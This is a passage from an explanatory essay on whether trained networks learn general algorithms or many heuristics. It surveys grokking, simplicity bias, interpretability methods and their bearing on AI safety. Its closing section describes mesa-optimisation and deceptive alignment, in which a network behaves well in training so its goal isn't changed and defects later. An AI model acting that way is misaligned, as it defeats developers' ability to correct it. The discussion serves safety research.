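Knowing what training tends to produce would also help us estimate what large models contain. Training lowers the loss, but many different sets of weights give a low loss on the same examples. A network trained on sums can memorise them, learn partial rules such as "the last digit is 5", or learn to add. Some researchers argue that training gradually moves towards the compact solution (here, learning to add), and others that it accumulates whichever partial rules lower the loss soonest.

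### Most weight settings give simple functions

One argument for compact solutions is based on counting the weight settings that produce each function. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) examines the parameter-function map, which links each setting of a network's weights to the function the network computes. If simple functions correspond to far more settings than complicated ones, a search through the settings will probably find a simple function that fits the data before it finds a complicated one.

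A single neuron shows the idea on a small scale. Suppose it has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and it outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero. If w₁, w₂ and b can each be −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 settings. In 16 of them, the output is the same for every input. The other 11 each give a different function, such as AND or OR.

The theory behind the argument predicts what form this bias would take in a network's map, but does not prove that the bias exists. Gradient descent, the usual training method, starts from one setting of the weights and follows the slope of the loss rather than picking weights at random, so it can reach a function that few settings produce.

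### Weight decay and the cheaper circuit

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, give an argument that does involve training. With weight decay, a network minimises

total loss = loss on the examples + (α/2) × P²

where P is the parameter norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) and α sets the strength of the decay. A network that already gets every training example right can still lower the first term by making its logits larger, but this usually takes larger weights, which raise the second term. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from a small norm. When two circuits both fit the examples, training strengthens the more efficient one and weakens the other.

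Which circuit is more efficient depends on the amount of data. A circuit that adds correctly needs no extra weight to handle new sums, while a memorising circuit needs more for nearly every one. Suppose memorising needs one unit of squared norm per example and the general circuit needs 2,000 units in total. Memorising is then more efficient for 1,000 examples and less efficient for 3,000. Varma and colleagues call the size at which the two are equally efficient, here 2,000 examples, the critical dataset size.

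Grokking also requires the network to learn the general circuit more slowly than the memorising one. In a simulation with two hand-made circuits, the network generalised at once if it learned both at the same speed, and never generalised if the general circuit was less efficient.

Varma and colleagues then tested the account on addition modulo 113. As the training set grew, networks trained on random answers, which they could only memorise, needed a larger norm to reach the same logits, but networks that relied almost entirely on the waves of the Clock algorithm did not. The account also predicted a behaviour they call ungrokking, which they believed nobody had reported. They continued training networks that had learned to add perfectly, but on a small subset of the sums. Below a certain subset size, accuracy on the other sums fell from near perfect to near zero, and that size did not depend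 on the strength of weight decay. A network can therefore lose an exact algorithm when memorising its new training data takes a smaller norm than the algorithm needs to reach the same logits.

They also trained 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 sums, slightly above their estimate of the critical size. At least six ended with partial accuracy on unseen sums, apparently because the two circuits were about equally efficient.

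All of this concerns a choice between memorising answers and learning a general algorithm, with no solutions in between. Varma and colleagues say that the sharp transition in grokking depends on the lack of intermediate solutions, and that realistic tasks probably involve many circuits with a wide range of speeds and efficiencies. Heuristics are intermediate solutions of this kind. In a language model, weight decay could favour broad heuristics over memorised answers without favouring an algorithm over the heuristics.

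### How the efficiency account has fared

Varma and colleagues acknowledge that networks sometimes grok without weight decay, and suggest that gradient descent has some other effect that also favours efficient circuits. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) found that weight decay often seems necessary because of rounding. After a network has fitted its training sums, it can keep lowering the loss by scaling up all its logits, which changes none of its answers. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number smaller than about one ten-millionth to 1 gives exactly 1, so once the right answer's logit is far enough above the rest, the computed loss is exactly zero and learning stops.

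Prieto and colleagues replaced the exponentials in the loss with a function that grows more slowly. The networks then grokked without weight decay, while their weight norm rose substantially. When the researchers instead removed the scaling direction from each update, the networks generalised without the long delay.

A falling norm may also be a result of generalisation rather than its cause, since a network that has found a general circuit can work with smaller weights. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) periodically reset the weights to their original norm, and the networks still generalised rapidly and consistently. The paper attributes grokking to the effective learning rate, meaning the size of each update relative to the weights.

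Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, trained networks with the weight norm fixed at various multiples of the value at which networks with no such constraint generalise. The networks grokked at each norm, but the time they took grew exponentially with the norm, so a norm 10 per cent higher roughly doubled the time. The effect changed in a network with layer normalisation, a rescaling step in most transformers, because the size of the weights then no longer determines the size of the output.

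Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, challenge the idea of a critical dataset size. They trained networks on 20 per cent of the sums modulo 107, and the networks did not generalise within 30,000 steps. Networks also trained to imitate a teacher network that had already grokked addition modulo 113 generalised quickly, even without weight decay. But 20 per cent is about 2,290 sums, more than Varma and colleagues used in the runs where some networks generalised only after millions of passes through the data. The networks without a teacher may have needed more time. The teacher's outputs also carry information from a finished algorithm, so the result doesn't show what networks learn from the answers alone.

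These experiments undermine the claim that a network needs weight decay or a shrinking norm to find a general circuit. They are weaker evidence about which circuit a network keeps under weight decay, where ungrokking is still good evidence that efficiency matters.

### The easiest cue first

The argument that training accumulates heuristics starts from the order in which networks learn. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes artificial data with several features, each enough to classify every example on its own. A single cut-off on the simplest feature separates the two classes, while the classes alternate in five or more bands along each of the others. After training, the researchers randomised some features and measured how often a network still ranked an example of one class above an example of the other.

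The networks still ranked every pair correctly without any of the complex features, but without the simplest feature they were right only half the time, which is chance. This held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and adding more complex features did not help.

The gradient helps explain why the networks ignored the rest. Its size for the right answer's logit is 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives that answer. With two classes, p starts at about 0.5. Once an easy cue has raised p to 0.99, the gradient is 0.01, a fiftieth of its starting size, so there is much less pressure to learn anything else. If the cue is wrong on 5 per cent of examples, those examples still produce large gradients, and the network will tend to learn whichever further rule corrects them most easily. Many repetitions of this process could build up a bag of heuristics.

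The simplest feature alone solved the task in these data, so relying on it caused no errors until the researchers changed the data. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, argue that many failures of deep learning come from such shortcuts, rules that work under familiar conditions and fail elsewhere. BagNet's use of fingers to recognise a tench is an example. They add that researchers in comparative psychology, education and linguistics know similar problems, so shortcuts may be common to all learning systems.

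The same order appears in image classifiers. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, found that networks first classify images by simple statistics, such as the average value of each pixel and how pairs of pixels vary together, and use more complicated patterns only later in training. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) reports a similar progression. This order is compatible with either side of the dispute, because a network that starts with crude statistics may still learn an algorithm if those statistics leave errors for further training to correct.

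### Rare skills, learned one at a time

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, start from a puzzle about large models. Their average loss falls smoothly as they grow, but particular abilities often appear suddenly. Michaud and colleagues propose that a network learns many separate skills, which they call quanta, in order of how often the training data need them. The k-th most common skill is needed with probability

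pₖ = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

where ζ(α+1) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that the loss on inputs that need a skill is b before the network learns it and a afterwards. A network that has learned the n most common skills then has an average loss of about

Lₙ ≈ a + (b − a) / (α · ζ(α+1)) × n^−α

With α = 1, b = 1 and a = 0, about 61 per cent of inputs need the most common skill, 15 per cent the second and 7 per cent the third. Adding up the probabilities of the skills that the network hasn't learned gives these losses:

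| Skills learned | Average loss | Drop in loss from the next skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.392 | 0.152 |
| 10 | 0.058 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.00006 |

Learning the eleventh skill cuts the loss from 1 to 0 on the inputs that need it but barely changes the average loss. The average loss curve is therefore smooth, even though the network learns each skill in one step.

Michaud and colleagues built a task from 500 small problems, some of which appeared much more often than others. Each problem was to determine whether three particular bits out of 100 contained an odd number of 1s. Networks learned individual problems suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, while their overall loss fell along a power law.

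In the Pythia language models, loss also followed a power law, with an exponent of 0.083 for the number of parameters, so a model ten times larger had a loss about 17 per cent lower. But the loss on most individual tokens fell at several points as model size increased, rather than just one. If the theory is right, most predictions depend on several skills, as the sums in Llama-3-8B depend on several rules. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) notes that the theory usually underestimates how steeply loss falls with the number of training steps.

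The evidence favours the view that training accumulates many separate skills, but it doesn't show whether those skills are heuristics or small algorithms. Michaud and colleagues count both recalling a fact and carrying out an algorithm as skills, so thousands of small exact algorithms could produce the smooth curve as easily as thousands of heuristics.

### Three meanings of "simple"

Both sides say that training favours simple solutions, but they define "simple" differently. In the counting argument, a simple solution is a function with a short description. In the efficiency account, it is a circuit with a small norm, and in work on shortcuts, it is a cue that a network learns easily. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that earlier studies of shortcuts had no general definition of a feature, and so relied on partly artificial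 data in which the features were obvious.

A short description, a small weight norm and ease of learning often don't go together. Deciding whether a string has an odd number of 1s takes a very short program, but it is hard to learn because knowing all the bits except one doesn't help to predict the answer. Memorised answers have no description shorter than the list itself, but a few of them need less norm than a general circuit and are easy to learn. With enough data, the Clock has a short description and a small norm, but the network memorises first because memorised answers are easier to learn.

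This also explains how people can call the same bias helpful or harmful. According to *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022), researchers often present it as a form of Occam's razor that helps networks generalise, while others blame it for adversarial examples and reliance on spurious cues. Favouring short, general rules does help networks generalise, but favouring easily learned cues may not.

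### When more data slows learning

An easy cue can also help a network find an algorithm. Lee and No (2026), in *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*, trained small transformers on the Needleman–Wunsch method, which biologists use to align DNA sequences. The network had to write out a table of 36 scores for two five-letter strings, with each score computed from its neighbours by a fixed rule. The training sets ranged from 200 to 100,000 examples.

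Networks needed the fewest weight updates to reach high accuracy on unseen strings when they were trained on an intermediate number of examples. Networks trained on larger sets needed more updates but fewer passes through the data.

The "faster memorization" in the title refers to fitting the training set in fewer updates. Adding examples had this effect around the training-set size at which networks began to generalise, and So and colleagues attribute it to a partly learned rule that already explains many examples. To measure memorisation on its own, they added four random bits to each answer, and networks took longer to memorise these bits as the data grew. With large training sets, the networks learned the whole table of 36 scores before the four bits.

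The slowdown also depends on the task. It appeared in four-digit multiplication when the network wrote out the partial products, but not in three-digit multiplication when the network gave the product directly. To find out why tasks differ, So and colleagues studied rows of 20 cells, each 0 or 1. A fixed rule determines each new cell from the cell above it and that cell's two neighbours. They measured how much one or two of those three cells reveal about the new one, where 1 bit means they determine it completely.

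| Rule | New cell is 1 when | Bits from the best single cell | Bits from the best two cells | Result with more data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | An irregular condition on all three cells holds | 0.094 | 0.75 | Faster, then steady |
| 90 | The left and right cells differ | 0 | 1 | Slower once it generalises |
| 150 | An odd number of the three cells are 1 | 0 | 0 | Rarely generalises |

Rule 110 has the least tidy description, but it was the easiest to learn because a single cell already helps the network predict the new cell. Under Rule 90, a single cell is no help if the rows are random. To provide a similar start, So and colleagues trained other networks on rows with 13 to 15 cells set to 1. If 14 cells are 1 and the left neighbour is 1, the right neighbour is also 1 with probability 13/19, so guessing 0 for the new cell is right 68 per cent of the time. With large training sets, these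 networks learned Rule 90 much faster, even though the tests used ordinary random rows.

Small random samples contain weaker versions of such cues by chance, and the cues fade as the sample grows. *Less Data, Faster Training* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) also attributes the advantage of small, repeated datasets to sampling biases. So and colleagues haven't measured similar cues in the alignment task, and their uneven rows differ from random ones in other ways too. Still, comparing Rule 90 with the artificial data in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* suggests that a cue leads to an algorithm when it leaves some answers wrong. In the artificial data, the easy cue classified everything correctly and learning stopped. Under Rule 90, the easy cue left about a third of the answers wrong, so the network could still reduce its errors by learning the full rule.

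### The same picture from two networks

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that ordinary training can produce a disorganised network even when its output is perfect. They compared two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour, so the researchers could display any neuron's activity as a picture and see how the network builds the skull.

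Kumar and colleagues compared two networks that produce an image of a skull. One came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by picking the ones they liked while the program varied the networks that generated them. The other was trained by gradient descent to reproduce the finished skull, and its neurons were far less organised. The researchers call its representation fractured, because it splits one concept into separate pieces, and entangled, because unrelated pieces affect one another. When they varied individual weights, networks more like the Picbreeder one were much better at changing one concept at a time.

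A network that draws a symmetrical skull can use one neuron, whose activity depends only on distance from the centre line, for both halves of the face. A fractured network might use separate neurons for each half and match the target picture just as well.

Kumar and colleagues think that any method aimed at a single fixed target could have this effect, not only gradient descent, and they acknowledge that their task is a toy problem. The Picbreeder networks also grew from small ones, with new parts built on earlier ones, which could account for much of the difference. Large language models learn from very varied text, where a shared circuit is more useful. Kumar and colleagues mention addition as a concept that training might split into separate parts, but Llama-3.1-8B uses the same 28 neurons for ordinary sums and for calculations with months, weekdays and hours.

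### Conditions that move the balance

**Data coverage and model size.** The outcome depends on the amount of data relative to the size of the network. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained transformers on division modulo a prime and also measured how fast they memorised random answers. Memorising took about 12 × e^(11.1f) passes, where f is the share of the network's storage capacity that the answers fill. This is about 37 passes when f is 0.1 and about 3,100 when it is 0.5. Small networks generalised without delay, even when they had room to memorise everything, because memorising would have taken them longer than generalising. Large networks memorised first. Larger primes gave larger training sets, and at 197 and 199 no size of network showed a delay in all ten runs. The training data also has to include cases where the easy cue fails, such as the stylised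 images that made a ResNet-50 rely on shape.

**Regularisation.** Weight decay helps only within a range. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports ten runs at each strength on arithmetic modulo 97:

| Weight decay | Runs that generalised | Average steps until they did |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 and 0.01 | 0 of 10 at each | – |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 |
| 1.0 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 |
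| 2.0 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 |
| 5.0 | 0 of 10 | – |

Weak weight decay leaves the memorised answers in place for the whole run, and very strong weight decay can keep the weights too small for the network to learn either solution.

A network with few layers can't carry out a long step-by-step procedure, so it must learn a parallel method or partial rules. Truong and colleagues cite work in which greater depth produced grokking without any explicit regularisation. Deeper networks don't necessarily learn algorithms, though, because extra layers also leave more room for separate rules.

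**Length of training.** Networks learn easy cues first, so a network trained briefly will rely on them more. An algorithm can take very long to emerge when data are scarce, because the time to grok rises faster than exponentially as the training set shrinks. A language model may have seen only a few examples of its rarer skills when training stops, so it could use compact algorithms for common skills while still relying on collections of cues for rare ones.

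The input format affects how easily a network can memorise. In the usual modular addition task, each number has its own input unit, and so its own set of weights. Prieto and colleagues instead gave each number a random code of 14 binary digits, so the numbers had to share weights. Accuracy on seen and unseen sums then rose together, without weight decay. Llama-3-8B has a separate token for every whole number up to 1,000, so it is closer to the usual task, in which memorising is easy.

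## What should an explanation look like if a network uses thousands of heuristics?

A flowchart is a good explanation of a procedure with a few steps that depend on one another. A flowchart of column addition for 27 + 38 has boxes for 7 + 8, the carry and the tens, and a reader can predict what goes wrong without any one of them. For a network like Llama-3-8B, with about 3,200 important neurons that each nudge some logits, a faithful flowchart would have 3,200 boxes, all with arrows into one box that adds up their effects.

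Showing only the largest boxes doesn't help much if the behaviour is spread over many neurons. Suppose ten neurons each add 1 to the right answer's logit and 3,190 others each add 0.01. The ten largest supply only 10 of the total 41.9, so a chart short enough to read would leave out most of the explanation.

### Bits for the rules, bits for the errors

Researchers can compare a short, inaccurate explanation with a long, accurate one by measuring both in bits:

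total length = bits to write down the rules + bits to correct the errors they leave

Suppose a network answers 10,000 questions about which of two lengths is greater. If an explanation mispredicts a share p of the network's answers, correcting its predictions takes about −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits per question. This is 0.469 bits when p is 10 per cent and 0.081 bits when p is 1 per cent.

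| Explanation | Bits for rules | Answers mispredicted | Bits for errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convert to the same unit and compare | 50 | 10% | 4,690 | 4,740 |
| 40 rules of 25 bits each | 1,000 | 1% | 808 | 1,808 |
| A list of all the answers | 10,000 | 0% | 0 | 10,000 |

The 40 rules explain the network better here because the network sometimes gets lengths wrong and the conversion procedure never does. With only 1,000 questions, the procedure would be the better explanation, at 519 bits compared with 1,081 for the rules. The two are equal at about 2,450 questions, so the more behaviour an explanation has to cover, the more rules it can justifiably include.

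Counting only errors in the outputs can favour a procedure the network doesn't use. Llama-3-8B gets about 97 per cent of the 90,601 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 300 right. Describing its answers as column addition plus a list of exceptions takes about 43,000 bits. If each of 3,200 neurons needs 20 bits for its rule and strength, a catalogue of them takes 64,000 bits, even if it predicts every answer. Column addition gives the shorter description, but it doesn't predict what happens when someone switches off the neurons for even results. If an explanation is supposed to describe the mechanism, its errors must include wrong predictions about such interventions.

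The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, uses a related measure called surprise accounting, described in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*. This measure adds the surprise in the explanation itself to the surprise that remains after the explanation. The explanation is usually for a single fact, such as a network's high accuracy.

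ARC's *AlgZoo* applies this to a network with ten parameters that picks the smaller of two numbers, x₀ and x₁, and is wrong about once in 13,000 tries. The difference between its two logits is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ take different values in six regions of the plane. ARC counts 14 bits for checking the signs and rough sizes of the weights, and 4 bits for checking which of a₀ and a₁ is larger in four of the regions. In the other two regions, a₀ and a₁ have to agree to within one part in 2¹¹, a coincidence that adds 11 bits per region. The total is 40 bits, with almost no surprise left over.

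ARC considers a network fully understood when the total surprise is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select the weights. That number can't exceed the length of the weights, which limits how long a useful list of rules can be. Checking the regions one by one works for a network with ten parameters, but the number of regions grows exponentially with depth and soon exceeds that limit.

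The standard is very demanding. ARC "more-or-less" understands a 32-parameter network that finds the second-largest of three numbers, but not a 432-parameter one that does the same for ten. ARC found clear roles for five of the larger network's 16 neurons. One holds approximately the largest number before the latest one. Using this idea, ARC built a network by hand that is 99 per cent accurate, compared with 95.3 per cent for the trained one. But most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections that ARC could not match to the hand-built version.

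### Catalogues of rules

The arithmetic and Othello studies both built catalogues by matching neurons to types of rule, but their coverage figures measure different things. In Llama-3-8B, 91 per cent of the important neurons received a label. In Othello-GPT, researchers found a closely matching neuron for 75.2 per cent of legal-move patterns.

Neither figure measures how much of the network's behaviour a reader could predict from the catalogue. About 290 of Llama-3-8B's 3,200 neurons have no label, and they could matter more than their number suggests. The labels also omit each rule's strength, which a reader needs to predict the answer.

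A catalogue of heuristics helps researchers find inputs on which the rules conflict and decide what to test. To count as an explanation of the network's behaviour, it should also include the strength of each rule and a measurement of how often the rules alone reproduce the network's outputs, mistakes as well as correct answers.

### Graphs of what mattered for one input

A graph for one input leaves out the rules that input doesn't use. To build one, researchers run the network on a prompt, calculate how much each active unit contributed to later units and to the answer, and remove the weak links. Examples include the work on Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer about Dallas and a graph for the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* describes the second, in which the words "plays" and "sport" promote several sports, including basketball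 and football, while the name promotes basketball and suppresses the others.

Such a graph can sometimes show why a model gave a particular answer, but it is much weaker evidence about how the model handles other prompts. Suppose one component adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3. A graph that leaves out both still gives the right total for this input, but it gives the wrong total for an input where only the first is active. Combining thousands of graphs doesn't solve this, because each may leave out components that matter on other inputs.

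### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition divides a network's weights, rather than the activity they produce, and tries to find parts that researchers can safely leave out. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) derived an early version from the goal of minimizing description length, the number of bits needed to describe the parts the network uses on any one input. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) lists three requirements: the parts must add up to the original weights, each input should need as few of them as possible, and each part should be simple.

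Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied the approach to a whole language model, though a small one with four layers and 67 million parameters. Their method has three main steps:

1. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of parts, W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …, where each part reads one direction v and writes one direction u.
2. A second network estimates how necessary each part is at each token, from 0 to 1.
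3. Training removes the unnecessary parts, fully or partially, and penalises any change in the output. Some of the removals are random. An adversary chooses others to do as much damage as possible.

The third step deals with the two components that cancel each other out. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, but an adversary can change it by removing just one, so the method has to treat both as necessary.

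Bushnaq and colleagues ended up with about 10,000 parts in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at any token. Many parts of the attention layers span several heads. For example, one pair detects "it" followed by a verb such as "is". In a proof of concept, the researchers edited the parts by hand to change how the model predicts emotions.

The decomposition loses some of the model's ability. Loss rose from 2.71 in the original model to 2.84 with random removals, and to between 2.94 and 3.02 when the researchers kept only the parts rated as necessary. The original model had reached that last range after about a tenth of its training. The adversary did more damage the longer it searched: KL divergence, a measure of how far two sets of predictions differ, was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness is not necessarily desirable,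 but they have not shown that the unused parts are safe to ignore in every combination.

The explanation is short for one input but not for the whole model. Listing 205 of the 10,000 parts takes about 2,700 bits per token. But each part consists of 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, so all the parts together contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, compared with about 28 million weights in the original model (excluding those that represent tokens). The advantage is that a person can study the parts separately.

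### Proofs that bound accuracy

A proof makes the remaining errors explicit. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63, with an average accuracy of 99.92 per cent. Each network has one attention head, which gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller and copies what it attends to.

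The simplest way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on all 16.8 million possible inputs. This requires no understanding of the network, but the proof is long. A shorter proof groups inputs together and assumes the worst about whatever differs within a group. For example, the order of the four numbers hardly affects these networks, so a proof can check only the worst order and still guarantee nearly the same accuracy. A researcher needs to know facts like this about the network to choose which inputs to group.

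| Proof | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | About 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Treat the network's paths separately, assume the worst order | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | About 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder bound on sums | About 2 million | 34.9% |

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs used more understanding of the network. Among proofs of similar length, those based on a more accurate description of the network proved tighter bounds on its performance. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to score any mechanistic explanation. The length of the proof reflects the explanation's simplicity, and the tightness of the bound reflects its accuracy.

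A bag of heuristics is hard for this method because a proof has to assume the worst case. Suppose 1,000 neurons each have an unexplained error of up to 0.1 in a logit. A proof has to allow for all the errors having the same sign, for a total of 100. If they are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the total will usually be around 3. Gross and colleagues ran into this problem even in their one-layer networks. When they simplified four matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual one, and the proof guaranteed nothing useful. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

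### Estimates that presume independence

ARC's alternative gives up the guarantee and estimates the typical case. In ARC's term "heuristic arguments", "heuristic" describes the researcher's reasoning, not rules inside a network. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) defined the estimators but left open how to formalise the reasoning behind them. According to *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), the basic principle is to presume that two quantities are independent unless there is an argument to the contrary.

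ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of an output that occurs only if three conditions hold, each with probability one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of the output is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this from random inputs would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but estimating the three probabilities separately and multiplying them takes about 3 million. If the conditions always occur together, the true probability is 10⁻⁶, and the product is a trillion times too low. The explanation therefore has to identify the dependences that matter, so that the estimator can correct for them.

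In this approach, an explanation is advice to an algorithm. ARC expects that it could be as long as the network and as hard for people to understand. ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that every network has an explanation of roughly this length or less that lets an estimator do at least as well as random sampling in the same computing time. The estimator has to work from the network's structure. If it ran 100 inputs and got the output 1 each time, it could include those 100 results in its estimate, but it could not assume anything about other inputs without a structural reason.

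The main result so far concerns networks with random weights. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes an algorithm that passes an approximate distribution of activity through the layers, without running the network on any input. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic operations, although it often took longer to run because ARC had not optimised it for the hardware. It sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than sampling could detect, with an error under 30 per cent. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes similar results for random mathematical problems.

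Training creates the kind of dependences that this algorithm ignores, so the result doesn't yet apply to trained networks. Even for the 432-parameter network, ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to match sampling's accuracy. ARC also lists other unsolved problems, such as handling real-world inputs like the ones ChatGPT receives.

### Explaining where the rules come from

A short program can generate some long lists of rules, such as the Othello patterns. When nobody knows such a program, researchers could explain how training produced the rules.

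The shortest description of this kind is the training recipe. The code, settings and random seed can reproduce the weights almost exactly for someone who already has the data, and they take far fewer bits than the weights. But the recipe doesn't help anyone predict a mistake without retraining the network and running it. An explanation therefore has to save computation as well as bits. ARC's second measure accounts for this by comparing the error of an estimate with the computing time it takes.

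In ARC's "train and explain" proposal, an algorithm would follow the training run and add to the explanation as the network acquires structure. It would take about as long as the training itself, and ARC estimates that this would roughly double the total computation. Another idea is to describe the weights as random draws from a structured distribution. An explanation would then give the pattern that thousands of neurons share and treat their individual differences as chance. ARC doubts that this idea works in its present form.

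A less formal account of training can already suggest where a network might fail. Michaud and colleagues propose that networks learn skills in order of how often the training data require them. If they are right, rules may be missing where examples were rare, though researchers still have to test the network there.

### Heuristics or features as the unit of study

Much interpretability research looks for features, such as the ones for Texas in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Under the heuristics hypothesis, the basic unit of explanation should be a simple operation that reads some features and writes others, such as "if there are whiskers and pointed ears, raise 'cat'". On this view, networks generalise by combining these operations in new ways, and even planning or a representation of a game board is made up of them. A list of features would then leave out the operations that connect them, like a list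 of a program's variables without its instructions.

People who favour this view would accept any list of heuristics that is accurate, complete, free of unnecessary rules and understandable, so it matters less to them that several explanations can fit one network. They distinguish between explaining one pass through the network, its behaviour on all the inputs of one task, and everything it does. One guess is that a single pass uses between a thousand and a million heuristics. The model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied uses 205 parts per token, or about 105,000 uses of a part in a 512-token text. That falls within the range, although one part may not be one heuristic.

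One objection to the heuristics hypothesis is that a large enough bag of heuristics can describe any computation. The hypothesis is testable only if it includes the claim that people can understand the individual rules. The 11 unexplained neurons in ARC's 432-parameter network don't support that claim so far. Simple rules are also the easiest to recognise, so researchers will find more of them whether or not they account for most of a network's behaviour. And the best tools for finding heuristics may be the ones already used to find features, in which case explaining networks with heuristics instead of features would make little practical difference.

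### Does a network with many mechanisms understand?

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, by the philosophers Beckmann and Queloz, starts from the idea that to understand something is to grasp how its parts are connected. They think a network can do this in three ways: by representing different descriptions of a thing as the same thing, by representing facts about the world, and by replacing many separate facts with one principle, as the modular addition network did.

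But they also think that language models contain a "motley mix" of mechanisms, which run in parallel with little central control. They compare a model's output to the verdict of a large committee whose members vary greatly in expertise. In one case they cite, researchers found a circuit that processes the logical form of an argument correctly, but other mechanisms that respond to the argument's content often outweigh it. The model is less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being "vegetations" and "institutions" than one about apples being fruit.

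An explanation of only the logical circuit would describe the circuit accurately but would still be wrong about the model, because it would leave out the relative strengths of the competing mechanisms. Beckmann and Queloz conclude more broadly that people have less reason to trust such a model, because they can't tell from its good answers whether a unifying principle or many shallow rules produced them.

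Good answers alone can't settle whether to trust a network, but a compact set of principles is only one possible reason for trust. If someone had a proof that a large collection of rules gives the right answer 99.9 per cent of the time, they could rely on those rules for the inputs the proof covers, whether or not the network understands anything.

Beckmann and Queloz also describe a rough way to separate the mechanisms. Researchers measured how much small changes to different weights raise a model's average loss. Changing weights that serve many kinds of input raises it a lot, while changing weights that serve only a few hardly affects it. Removing the second kind of weight suppressed recitation of memorised text and answers to factual questions when the model had no source to consult, but largely preserved logical reasoning. An explanation could therefore describe the shared mechanisms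 in detail and summarise the special cases statistically, which would also shorten it.

### Choosing an explanation for a purpose

To predict failures, researchers need rules with strengths, because many failures occur where rules conflict. A graph for one input is better for finding the cause of a failure that has already happened. Neither helps much with failures that occur once in a billion inputs, since nobody may ever have seen one. Estimates based on independence are meant for these rare failures, but ARC first has to make them work on trained networks.

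Parameter decomposition is the most promising form of explanation for editing behaviour, because each part is a piece of the network's weights and the method measures which inputs depend on it. Anyone making an edit still has to check the result, because other heuristics may compensate for the one that changed. A short list of the most influential neurons may be enough for a crude edit, such as suppressing one kind of answer.

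Only a proof can guarantee a bound on a network's performance, and the guarantee holds only for the inputs and the measure of performance that the proof specifies. The compact proofs of Gross and colleagues cover networks with one attention head and no neuron layers, which are much simpler than language models.

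## Why does the answer matter for AI safety?

Much of the concern about advanced AI is that systems could competently pursue goals their developers did not intend. If a network held its goal in one place and chose its actions by a general method, developers could in principle read the goal and change it. If its behaviour instead came from thousands of separate rules, there might be no goal to read. The dispute over how networks add numbers therefore bears on what a wrong goal would look like inside a network and whether anyone could find it.

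### Networks that search for a goal

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term mesa-optimisation for cases where a trained network is itself an optimiser, meaning that it searches through possible actions or plans for the one that best meets some objective. That objective may differ from the one that training rewarded. The two objectives can favour the same behaviour on every training example and still lead to different behaviour elsewhere.

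An agent trained on a platform game learned to travel to the right instead of going for the coin, which had always been at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent could still get past the obstacles, but it went to the wrong place.

Hubinger and colleagues were most concerned about what they call deceptive alignment, in which a network models the training objective well enough to pursue it, but only as a means to a different goal of its own. The network might behave well during training so that developers don't change its goal, then stop behaving well once it no longer needs to.

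### Could developers replace the goal?

John Wentworth, in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposes a direct remedy that he calls "Just Retarget the Search":

1. Find the network's internal concept for what developers want it to pursue, such as the user's intention.
2. Find the part of the network that carries out the search.
3. Rewire the search so that it aims at that concept.

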